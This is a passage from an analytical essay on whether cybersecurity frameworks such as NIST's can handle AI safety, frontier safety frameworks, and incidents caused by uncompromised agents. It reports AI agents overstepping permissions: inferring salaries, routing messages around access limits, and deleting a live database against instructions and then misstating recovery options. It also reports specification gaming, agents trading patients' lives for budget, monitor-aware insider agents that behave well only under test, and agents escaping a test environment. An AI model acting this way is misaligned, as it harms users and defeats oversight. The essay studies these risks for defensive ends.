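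Organisations that manage safety risks may still leave out attacks, as happened with medical devices. US manufacturers already had to manage the safety risks of their designs, and an attacker who reprograms an insulin pump is clearly a hazard to the patient. Yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues saw the same neglect in AI. In one technical report on a Meta language model, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a discussion of AI security.

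The two aims can also conflict. Training a model on manipulated inputs can make it harder to fool, but often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. A hiring model trained to resist doctored CVs might therefore assess honest applicants less accurately. A company has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and it can't do that sensibly if its security team never sees the hazard analysis.

Engineers can combine safety and security without merging them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) makes safety the overall aim and links weaknesses in an agent's components to the harm they could cause users. It covers both prompt injection and coordination mistakes that involve no attacker. This approach is close to Khlaaf's proposal, and it meets the objection from Qi and colleagues as long as somebody does the security analysis properly.

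### Who uses the system, where and on whom

Programmers routinely judge a program by its inputs and outputs alone. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this does not work for fairness, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools inside them.

Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developer might guarantee that the difference in treatment between racial groups will stay below a certain limit if a court uses the recommended thresholds. But the software only advises the judge. If she overrules it in only some cases, the guarantee may no longer hold, even though the software hasn't changed. A recruiter who overrules the hiring model mainly for people from his old university would have the same effect.

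The setting also affects which errors matter most. When a model screens CVs, wrongly rejecting an applicant ends that person's chances, while wrongly accepting one wastes an interview. When a model predicts crime, wrongly labelling a person dangerous can keep them in jail. Developers who move a "fair" model from one setting to another may therefore prioritise avoiding the wrong errors. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap. It adds to the problem that people define fairness in conflicting ways.

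In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this argument into a plan for testing at three levels. For misinformation, testers would measure how often a model makes false statements, whether its users believe them, and whether its wide use damages public trust in shared sources of information. An error-prone model used by experts who check everything may do less harm than a more accurate one whose users have stopped checking. The researchers surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023 and found that most covered only the model itself.

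Cybersecurity risk also depends on context. The same software flaw is more dangerous in a hospital than in a library catalogue, and the CSF lets each organisation set its priorities accordingly. But a security team can usually establish that a flaw exists before assessing how much it matters, whereas a team evaluating the court software can't tell whether there is a problem until it has observed how judges use it.

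An operational design domain partly addresses this because it records the application and the people involved, but it works less well when a system changes its own surroundings. The ACLU gives the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. The police send more officers to the neighbourhoods it picks and make more arrests there, and those arrests lead the software to pick the same neighbourhoods again. The ACLU therefore wanted NIST to tell organisations to keep measuring the setting as well as the system.

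It is hard to say where such measurement should stop. Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can design for every social circumstance, and suggest that developers include at least one social element, such as the judge's behaviour, in their analysis. This modest standard lets the organisation choose the element, so a company could study its recruiters carefully and still overlook what happens to the people they reject.

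Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the policies leading AI developers write for their most capable models provide something closer to security than to safety, because they keep a model within limits that the developer sets. Safety would require evidence that society tolerates the remaining risk from the model and everyone who deploys and uses it. The criticism is less convincing where the limits concern biological or chemical weapons, since those limits exist to protect outsiders. Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risks, but objects that the developer still decides how much protection is enough.

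### Whether to build the system at all

The ACLU told NIST in September 2022 that its draft should help organisations decide whether to build or use an AI system at all. The draft already mentioned "go/no-go" decisions and shutting systems down, but the ACLU thought it made stopping seem drastic, when the reason to stop is often mundane, such as a simpler method that works as well. A government might spend millions on software to detect benefit fraud, millions more on auditing it, and millions more on compensating people it wrongly cut off. Doing without the software could be cheaper, even if the government paid out more in benefits.

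The ACLU wanted organisations to record the alternatives they considered, including those without AI, and to review that record for as long as they used the system. It also wanted them to announce in advance what would make them withdraw the system. Selbst and colleagues explain why developers seldom consider going without AI by themselves. A team that starts with a model and gradually accounts for more of its social setting may improve the model, but never asks whether to have one.

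This question does not arise in the same way under the CSF. An organisation may avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, but a hospital's security team normally assumes the hospital needs a patient database and works out how to protect it. The AI RMF could set stricter expectations for its users, but it is voluntary, and the ACLU considered it unrealistic to expect companies to abandon a product they had invested in. The ACLU's own examples are more encouraging. Besides Amazon's hiring program, it cites Microsoft's decision to end general public access to image analysis tools that guessed people's emotions, gender and age.

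A decision not to build a system has to take account of what people would do instead. The engineering company's model learned its bias from the company's recruiters. If the company scraps the model and hands the CVs back to the recruiters, female applicants may do no better, so the company would need to examine the recruiters' decisions as carefully as the model's.

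## The case from dangerous capabilities

Researchers who study the most capable AI models worry about harms such as biased hiring, but also about catastrophes, such as a biological attack using a weapon that a model helped make. They argue that these models need a framework based on what a model can do. The framework should set a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen the model's safeguards or stop. Twelve AI companies have published frameworks that try to do this.

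### The model as both asset and hazard

A bank secures its customer database because the data are valuable. If it keeps thieves out and the records correct, the database is unlikely to hurt anyone. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are also valuable, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. But the model may also be dangerous, so its developer has to protect it from outside threats and also prevent it from causing harm. Khlaaf calls the first problem security and the second safety.

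Preventing the theft of a model's weights protects both the developer's investment and the public. A developer may train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and run separate programs that screen what customers ask. A thief who has the weights can leave out the screening and retrain the model to answer. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither the use of their products nor the theft of their weights will make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

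The aims differ when nobody steals the model's weights. A paying customer may get around the model's restrictions (a jailbreak). An employee may misuse an internal version with fewer restrictions. A model may also act on a goal that its developer never intended, for instance by manipulating how its successor is trained. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that companies restrict every insider, including the chief executive.

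Anthropic relied on this difference in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard for dangerous models at the time did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger from biological weapons was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. For models that automate AI research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the models themselves. A bank couldn't use this reasoning to justify weaker protection for its database, because the theft of customer data is itself the loss it wants to prevent.

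Some cybersecurity products are hazards as well as assets. Companies sell software for testing a client's defences, and criminals use some of it for real break-ins. The CSF would help such a company protect its own servers, but it offers little guidance on what buyers do with the product. So the reversal isn't unique to AI, but it matters more for a general-purpose model, which may help with many kinds of attack and whose misuse could kill thousands of people.

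### From NIST's concept paper to the AI RMF

As early as the 2021 concept paper that mentioned catastrophic risk and alignment, NIST wanted the information gathered under the Map function to inform decisions "to stop development or to refrain from deployment". But it didn't specify which capabilities should lead an organisation to stop.

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to supply some of the missing detail. They assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write in-depth guidance on catastrophic risk for the first version of the AI RMF, so they drafted short passages that NIST could insert. They checked these passages for clarity, cost and compatibility with existing standards, including the CSF.

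Barrett and colleagues kept most of the impact scale in SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessment, but added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They also ask developers to identify how people could misuse a system, as well as its intended uses.

Barrett and colleagues thought that general-purpose models needed a separate profile, which would take longer to write. Such a model can underlie many products, so a single weakness might cause failures in several high-stakes fields at once. For example, if hospitals and power companies both built software on the same model, a flaw in it could affect both.

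UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) draws on the cybersecurity pattern rather than rejecting it. It traces a path from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) through two other NIST documents to a scale that includes a "catastrophic adverse effect", and uses this precedent to defend the sentence in NIST's draft about ceasing work where catastrophic risks are present.

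In the final framework, NIST kept the sentence but changed its scope from systems that present the highest risk to systems whose risk is unacceptable, which each organisation judges for itself. Barrett and colleagues revised their paper a month after the framework came out, and wrote that NIST still treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. A developer that wants to follow the sentence has to work out for itself which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and which results should make it stop.

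### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers' own frameworks address those questions. The twelve companies made a commitment to publish them at a summit on AI in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe an "if-then" relationship between a model's capabilities and its safeguards. In a complete framework it works as follows:

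1. The developer names a dangerous capability. Most companies cover two to four areas, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. A few also work out how the harm would come about. For example, xAI describes five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, which lets testers look for the steps where a model would help most.

2. It sets a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.

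3. Testers find out whether a model has reached the threshold. They try to draw out everything the model can do, as a determined attacker would, and test again as models improve. The South Korean company Naver plans to do this every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

4. The developer attaches safeguards to the threshold. Containment measures prevent the theft or escape of the weights, deployment measures prevent misuse, and assurance processes provide evidence that the model will not cause harm by itself. At its weapons threshold, Anthropic screens the model's conversations, exempts only trusted users from the screening, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and takes precautions against theft.

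5. Senior managers decide whether to go ahead. If the safeguards meet the required standard, the company can release the model or train a stronger one. If they don't, it holds the model back until they do.

A CSF profile also compares what an organisation has with what it needs, but the CSF doesn't say when a gap should halt operations, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how long it can accept one. The regional bank that has never tried to restore its backups would add a test to its action plan and stay open in the meantime. In a frontier safety framework, a large enough gap should stop the release or the training.

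A bank chooses its target profile to suit its business and risk tolerance, whereas a frontier developer's target depends on what its latest model can do. A single test result can therefore mean the company needs more safeguards, even though its existing defences have not weakened. An inventory of models would not reveal this shortfall, because the developer could list every model it owns without knowing which had crossed a capability threshold.

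### How firm the commitments are

In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

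Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal without devising new provisions.

The companies' commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short were weak, and none scored above 50%. Meta would stop only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which might exempt a model no more dangerous than one already on the market. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were unjustifiable. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. No company gave a measurable standard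 for its defences against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

The frameworks also have gaps in the steps before a decision to stop. All twelve companies scored 10% or less for identifying kinds of risk not already on their lists. None specified how much risk it would accept in terms of both the severity and the probability of harm. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm would be too high.

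The scores for safeguards support part of the case for extending cybersecurity. Amazon received the highest score for containment, 74%, for nearly three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. The highest score for assurance against loss of control was 30%, and the median was 6%. Amazon could use methods that security engineers had refined for decades, whereas the companies mostly described assurance as a subject for research. Even with established methods available, xAI and Naver both received 0% for containment.

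The study measured what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may be better or worse. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one that makes detailed promises could score well. The researchers also had some stake in the results. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third, and Siméon Campos, a co-author, had led the work that the criteria came from.

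### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to bind the company unilaterally if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

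Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry. It still promises to delay development in two situations, which depend on its competitors as well as on its own model. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk better than it has. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

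In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company added this threshold because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

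Doubling the rate of progress means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer moving at double speed would achieve in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect, because twice the research effort may produce less than twice the progress.

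The policy applies to a doubling that Anthropic has observed or one that it expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the announcement appeared in an amended prospectus on 10 November. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document dated 9 November said that Anthropic's newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

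Anthropic had good reason to look ahead, because by the time a test shows that progress has accelerated, the research that caused the acceleration is over. A company that waited for the result might introduce its safeguards too late. A CSF current profile has no forward-looking element, since it records what an organisation has already achieved.

But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than double. Zinner reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the speed-up was 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had figures to examine, but in the November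 prospectus Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious research on security, records of all critical AI development, tests of the model's alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In a statement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei gave two main reasons for waiting at least six weeks: improving the security of the weights and improving the model's alignment. Anthropic thus treated its next model as both an asset and a hazard. Amodei called the delay proactive and said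 no incident had prompted it.

### Adding thresholds as a profile

People who favour the cybersecurity pattern can reply that NIST could add thresholds to the AI RMF in a profile, much as the Berkeley researchers proposed. Developers could name dangerous capabilities under Map, test for them under Measure, and decide whether to continue under Manage. The AI RMF already includes a sentence about ceasing development.

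Anthropic's rewritten policy makes this reply more plausible. Earlier versions listed the controls that each capability level would require, but Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. The policy now describes what a developer should be able to show, for instance that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm autonomously. Like a CSF outcome, this leaves the choice of method to the organisation.

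Still, the profile would have to do several things that CSF profiles don't. It would need a different target for each level of capability, and tests to determine which one applies. If a model crossed the weapons threshold in March, the developer would have to switch to the stricter target at once, even if it had planned its next review for December. The profile would also have to prohibit certain actions, such as releasing the model or training a larger one, until the developer met that target.

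Someone outside the company would have to judge whether it had met the target. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. NIST can't enforce its guidance, so lawmakers would have to provide for enforcement. California already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

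The hardest requirement would be a common threshold. If each company chose its own, two developers with equally dangerous models could follow the same profile and reach opposite decisions about releasing them. If companies also judged their safeguards against those of their competitors, they could all lower their standards together. NIST would therefore have to define unacceptable risk for at least a few capabilities, a task it has so far left to the organisations that use its frameworks.

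## Does harm by an uncompromised system count as a security incident?

Developers use capability thresholds to decide what to do before anything goes wrong. After something goes wrong, an organisation that follows the CSF has to decide whether to declare an incident and start its response. Staff may not know whether to declare one if an AI agent does harm with permissions its owner gave it and nobody has attacked it.

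Critics of the cybersecurity pattern claim that cybersecurity presupposes an attacker and ignores accidents, which is false. They also claim that its definition of an incident misses harmful actions by a system that had permission to act. This second claim is partly true, to an extent that depends on the rules the organisation has written for its agents.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic (2026) made the second claim in its March filing to NIST on the security of AI agents. It argued that NIST's guidance on securing AI covers outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse one, but not an uncompromised agent that does harm within its permissions. It gave three examples:

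- A user asks an agent to get rid of all the past month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only what that person sent last month, but the agent deletes everything in either group.
- An agent without access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent that may not use the human resources (HR) system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

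The first mistake could be large. Suppose 1,000 emails arrived last month, 40 of them from a colleague who has sent 500 over the years. The user wanted to delete only those 40, but the agent deletes every email that arrived last month or came from the colleague, which is 1,460 emails (1,000 + 500 − 40).

Nothing malfunctions in any of these cases. Anthropic points out that agents are useful because they find methods the user did not specify, and that the same ability produces the harm. Whether a method is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see. Leaving a note in a colleague's calendar might be a sensible way to reach them when the mail server is down, or it might get around a rule against contacting anyone.

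Anthropic compares these cases with the federal definition of an incident, which it describes as an event that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". It thinks neither part of the definition fits. The agent arguably had authority, because it used calendar access that the user had given it. And the harm is often an action in the world, not a change to information. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave NIST the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. Nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any data, but the company that renewed owes the money.

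Anthropic found the same gap in five NIST documents:

- NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2) excludes failures that come from design flaws.
- Its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1) excludes accidental harm to public safety.
- The April 2024 draft of its profile for generative AI (AI 600-1) included misaligned and badly specified goals, but the final version in July left them out.
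- Its guidance on developing AI software securely (SP 800-218A) excludes deployment and operation.
- Its guide to incident response (SP 800-61) illustrates incidents with seven examples, and every one involves an attacker.

Anthropic considers each of these limits reasonable by itself but objects that together they leave out the agent as a source of harm. Anthropic sells agents, and it asked NIST for shared terms and better measurement instead of technical mandates. It did not want a strict test of failure, because whether something counts as a failure can depend on what the user intended and what happened afterwards.

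### The other half of the definition

The legal definition has a second half that Anthropic does not discuss. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), which apply to the information security of federal agencies, an incident is an occurrence that does either of two things:

1. It puts one of the three security properties in actual or imminent danger, "without lawful authority".
2. It violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

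An acceptable use policy sets out what people may do with an organisation's computers. For instance, it might forbid staff from installing their own software. The second half of the definition does not mention attackers or lawful authority, and does not require any danger to the three security properties.

The provision is not obscure either. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current version of SP 800-61, print both halves of the definition on the same page as the seven attackers. The Department of Homeland Security's contracting rules repeat both halves in their *Definitions*. An older wording from SP 800-61, which one federal team's *Incident Response Guide* quotes and calls "deliberately broad", defines an incident only in terms of violations of policy and standard practice. The definition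 in 18F's *Security incidents*, a handbook page for a government technology team, omits "without lawful authority".

The table applies both halves of the legal definition to Anthropic's examples and Docusign's.

| What the agent does | Does it endanger security without authority? | Does it break a law or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes too many emails | Disputed, because the user did ask for deletions | Only if a rule required someone to keep them |
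| Sends a message through the calendar | Probably not, unless the message reveals something confidential | Yes, if the policy forbids getting around limits on access |
| Works out salaries | Disputed, because it had permission to read every document | Yes, if the policy protects salaries and not just the HR system |
| Renews a $1 million contract | No | Only if the security or acceptable use policy limits what agents may sign |

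The second half can therefore cover the calendar message and the salaries, if the organisation has a suitable policy and has made clear that it applies to agents as well as employees. The law requires only an "occurrence" that amounts to a violation, so a person need not have committed it.

The salaries may fall under the first half too. Anthropic sees no technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent had permission to read each document. But the U.S. Code defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including ways of protecting personal privacy. If the company kept the agent out of the HR system to keep salaries private, the agent got around that restriction by deducing them from documents it was allowed to read. Database specialists have worried about this kind of deduction for decades.

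The deleted emails are the hardest case to classify. The agent's reading of the request is arguably the more literal one, since the user named two sets of emails and the agent deleted both. Unless someone had a duty to keep the emails, the agent broke no rule, and an organisation can't write a policy that forbids misunderstandings.

The second half is also too broad if read literally. It includes any violation of "law", so the engineering company whose hiring model marked women down might have a security incident if it broke discrimination law. A company that followed this reading would send employment disputes to its security team. A judge could reasonably limit the word to laws on information security, given the statute it appears in.

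### Permission to use a tool

Authority may also be narrower than Anthropic assumes. A bank clerk whose job is to transfer money has the password to the payment system. If she transfers a customer's savings to her own account, the password works, but the bank has not authorised the transfer. By the same reasoning, a user who lets an agent delete emails authorises it to delete only the ones the user wants gone, so the other 1,420 deletions were unauthorised. Anthropic says only that its agents "arguably" have lawful authority.

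The comparison with the clerk is weaker when an agent honestly misunderstands its authority, because the clerk knows she is exceeding hers. It is stronger when an agent enters someone else's computers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had not authorized the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, whatever OpenAI had allowed them to do.

Security teams already call people who, like the clerk, do harm with legitimate access "insider threats". Ericsson told NIST that agents are "new insiders". In *NIST RFI Response*, a filing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, Mallah (2026) calls an agent with legitimate access and misaligned goals a "synthetic insider threat". Mallah expects such an agent to be harder to catch than a person because it has no colleagues who might notice it behaving oddly. It can also collect data and passwords in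 small steps that the rules each allow, and a capable agent might work out what the monitoring looks for.

Mallah therefore recommends treating the gradual build-up of access and knowledge as a warning sign, even if no single action has set off an alarm. Mallah also recommends that testers observe agents covertly over long periods, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well until it is over. This advice suits an agent that pursues a goal of its own, but it would have done little to prevent the deletion of the emails, because that agent was trying to help and had nothing to hide.

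### Threats without attackers

The claim that cybersecurity ignores accidents does not survive a look at how NIST tells organisations to assess risk. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, SP 800-30, lists four types of threat source:

- Adversarial sources are people, groups or states that try to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. They include insiders.
- Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work.
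- Structural sources are failures of equipment, software, or controls such as cooling, for example because of age or unexpected operating conditions.
- Environmental sources are natural disasters, and failures of infrastructure outside the organisation's control, such as the power grid.

The guide explains that a server could go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Assessors rate attackers by their capability, intent and choice of targets, and other causes by how widely their effects would spread.

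The best-known recent example is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made its program look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Windows crashed on about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. This was a failure of availability without an attack. Technicians still identified the cause, withdrew the update and restored the machines, many by hand, much as they would have after an attack.

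It is unclear whether the CrowdStrike outage counts as a security incident. Customers had authorised CrowdStrike to install updates, so on Anthropic's reading of "lawful authority" the outage would not qualify under the first half of the definition. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said the same day that it was "not a security incident or cyberattack". Others would say that customers had authorised only working updates. The uncertainty about authorised but unwanted actions is therefore older than AI agents, and it did not stop organisations from responding to the outage.

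However, SP 800-30 has no obvious place for an uncompromised agent. The agent is not a person making a mistake, and its software has not broken down. An agent with a misaligned goal has capabilities and perhaps targets, like an attacker, but it may intend no harm. NIST offers its list of threat sources as an example for organisations to adapt, so they could add a fifth type. They would have more trouble with the guide's definition of a threat, which covers "unauthorized" access to information and unauthorised changes to it, as well as denial of service. NIST also counts an administrator's mistakes as threats, so valid access cannot by itself make an action authorised.

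NIST had recognised the problem before Anthropic wrote to it. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* listed three kinds of risk that come from the models inside agents. The first two were attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. The third was that "uncompromised models" might threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives or through specification gaming. Specification gaming means meeting a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose, as when a programming agent told to make all the tests pass deletes the ones that fail.

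NIST thus accepted that the cause could be the model itself, but still described the harm in terms of the three security properties. The deleted emails would qualify because the user has lost information, but the $1 million renewal would not.

### What happens in practice

Anthropic's examples are hypothetical, but similar accidents have happened. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate customers'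 development databases from their live ones.

This case fits the legal definition better than Anthropic's examples do. The agent destroyed information and made it unavailable. It was technically able to do so, but Lemkin had explicitly refused permission. If he had written his instruction into a security procedure, the deletion would have met the second half of the definition as well. The remedy was also an ordinary security measure, blocking the agent's access to the live database so that it could not delete it for any reason.

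*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used repeated trials to study how uncompromised agents usually behave, which one accident can't show. The researchers gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Nobody attacked the agents, and none had a hostile role. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

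No program could both catch 27 of the 28 cases and stay within the budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating *n* of the 100 patients cost an average of $500 + $35*n* per patient. Catching 27 cases required treating at least 27 people, at an average of $1,445. The budget covered treatment for at most 14, which would miss at least half the cases. Patients whose cases were missed died, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget.

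Teams chose the money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, which meant missing 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An operator therefore could not have used tests of a single agent, or the same team's results on another task, to predict how a team would behave.

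Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer was assigned one part of the program and usually kept to it. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would miss patients, and try to fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage in the sepsis task fell from 24 percentage points to 4. The adjustment relied on another Claude model to read the transcripts. That model had access to the result of each run, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

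Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The CSF recommends something similar under Govern, where an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities.

The researchers tested only Claude models, in simulated tasks whose goals they had deliberately made incompatible. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which also supported the study through a fellowship programme. The results show that cooperative agents can produce dangerous work without any attack, but they do not show how often this happens in hospitals.

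A hospital that used one of these programs would probably not have a security incident under either half of the federal definition, because the program would not expose or corrupt any records and nobody would have broken a security policy. The agents would have sacrificed one of the client's two goals for the other. Safety engineers would call the program a hazard, but a security team that looked for stolen passwords and unusual network traffic would find neither.

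### California's definition

California's legislators took a different approach and defined incidents mainly by the harm they do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
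- A catastrophic risk results in harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
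- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the first of these necessarily involves a security breach. A developer would have to report the deception described in the last even if it had injured no one. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

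The two definitions overlap little. If a thief copied a model's weights and never used them, the theft would be an incident under the federal definition but not under California's, because nobody would be hurt. The deleted emails, the salaries and the $1 million renewal fee fall far below California's thresholds. Even if patients died, the sepsis program might not count. The law does not define losing control of a model, and agents that made a bad choice between two of their client's goals were arguably still under control. Even if it did count, the model's developer, not the hospital, would have to report it, and the developer might never hear about the deaths.

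California has shown that legislators can define an incident without assuming an intruder. But its definition covers only disasters and their warning signs, so it would not help a company whose agent has just wiped a database.

### Writing criteria for agents

Organisations can write rules for agents into their acceptable use policies without waiting for a new official definition. Anything that breaks those rules will then meet the second half of the federal definition. The wording matters because "agents may not open the HR system" would not cover the inferred salaries, whereas "agents may not obtain salary information" would.

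However, nobody can foresee every unwanted route an agent might take, and a rule forbidding agents from doing anything their users did not intend would turn every misunderstanding into an incident. 18F told its staff to report anything suspicious, because its response teams were used to false alarms. That policy works when people only occasionally notice something odd, but Anthropic says an agent can take hundreds of actions in a session. A team that had to investigate each small mistake would soon stop reading the reports.

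An organisation could limit the number of incidents by counting only harm that can't be undone. Mallah wants organisations to classify an agent's tools partly by whether their effects are reversible, and they could classify incidents the same way. If the agent moved the 1,460 emails to a trash folder, the user could restore them and nobody else would need to know. If it permanently erased them, that would be an incident, even though the request and the misunderstanding were the same.

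Criteria like these would let staff recognise most harm by uncompromised agents, so the CSF's assumption that people can recognise a bad event would need adjusting but would still hold. The assumption is much weaker for the sepsis program. Each missed patient might look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and the hospital would discover the pattern only by comparing the program's decisions with patients' later outcomes. The hospital could declare an incident whenever the program caught fewer than 95% of cases over some period, but its doctors would have to choose that figure and collect the results, because the security team could not tell who had sepsis.

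## A test case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The sepsis experiment was a simulation, but in July 2026 AI agents that no attacker had altered broke into a real company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents left the test environment, entered Hugging Face's systems and stayed there for about two days. OpenAI did not find out until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Security engineers, safety engineers and people who study dangerous capabilities can all test their views against this incident.

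### What happened

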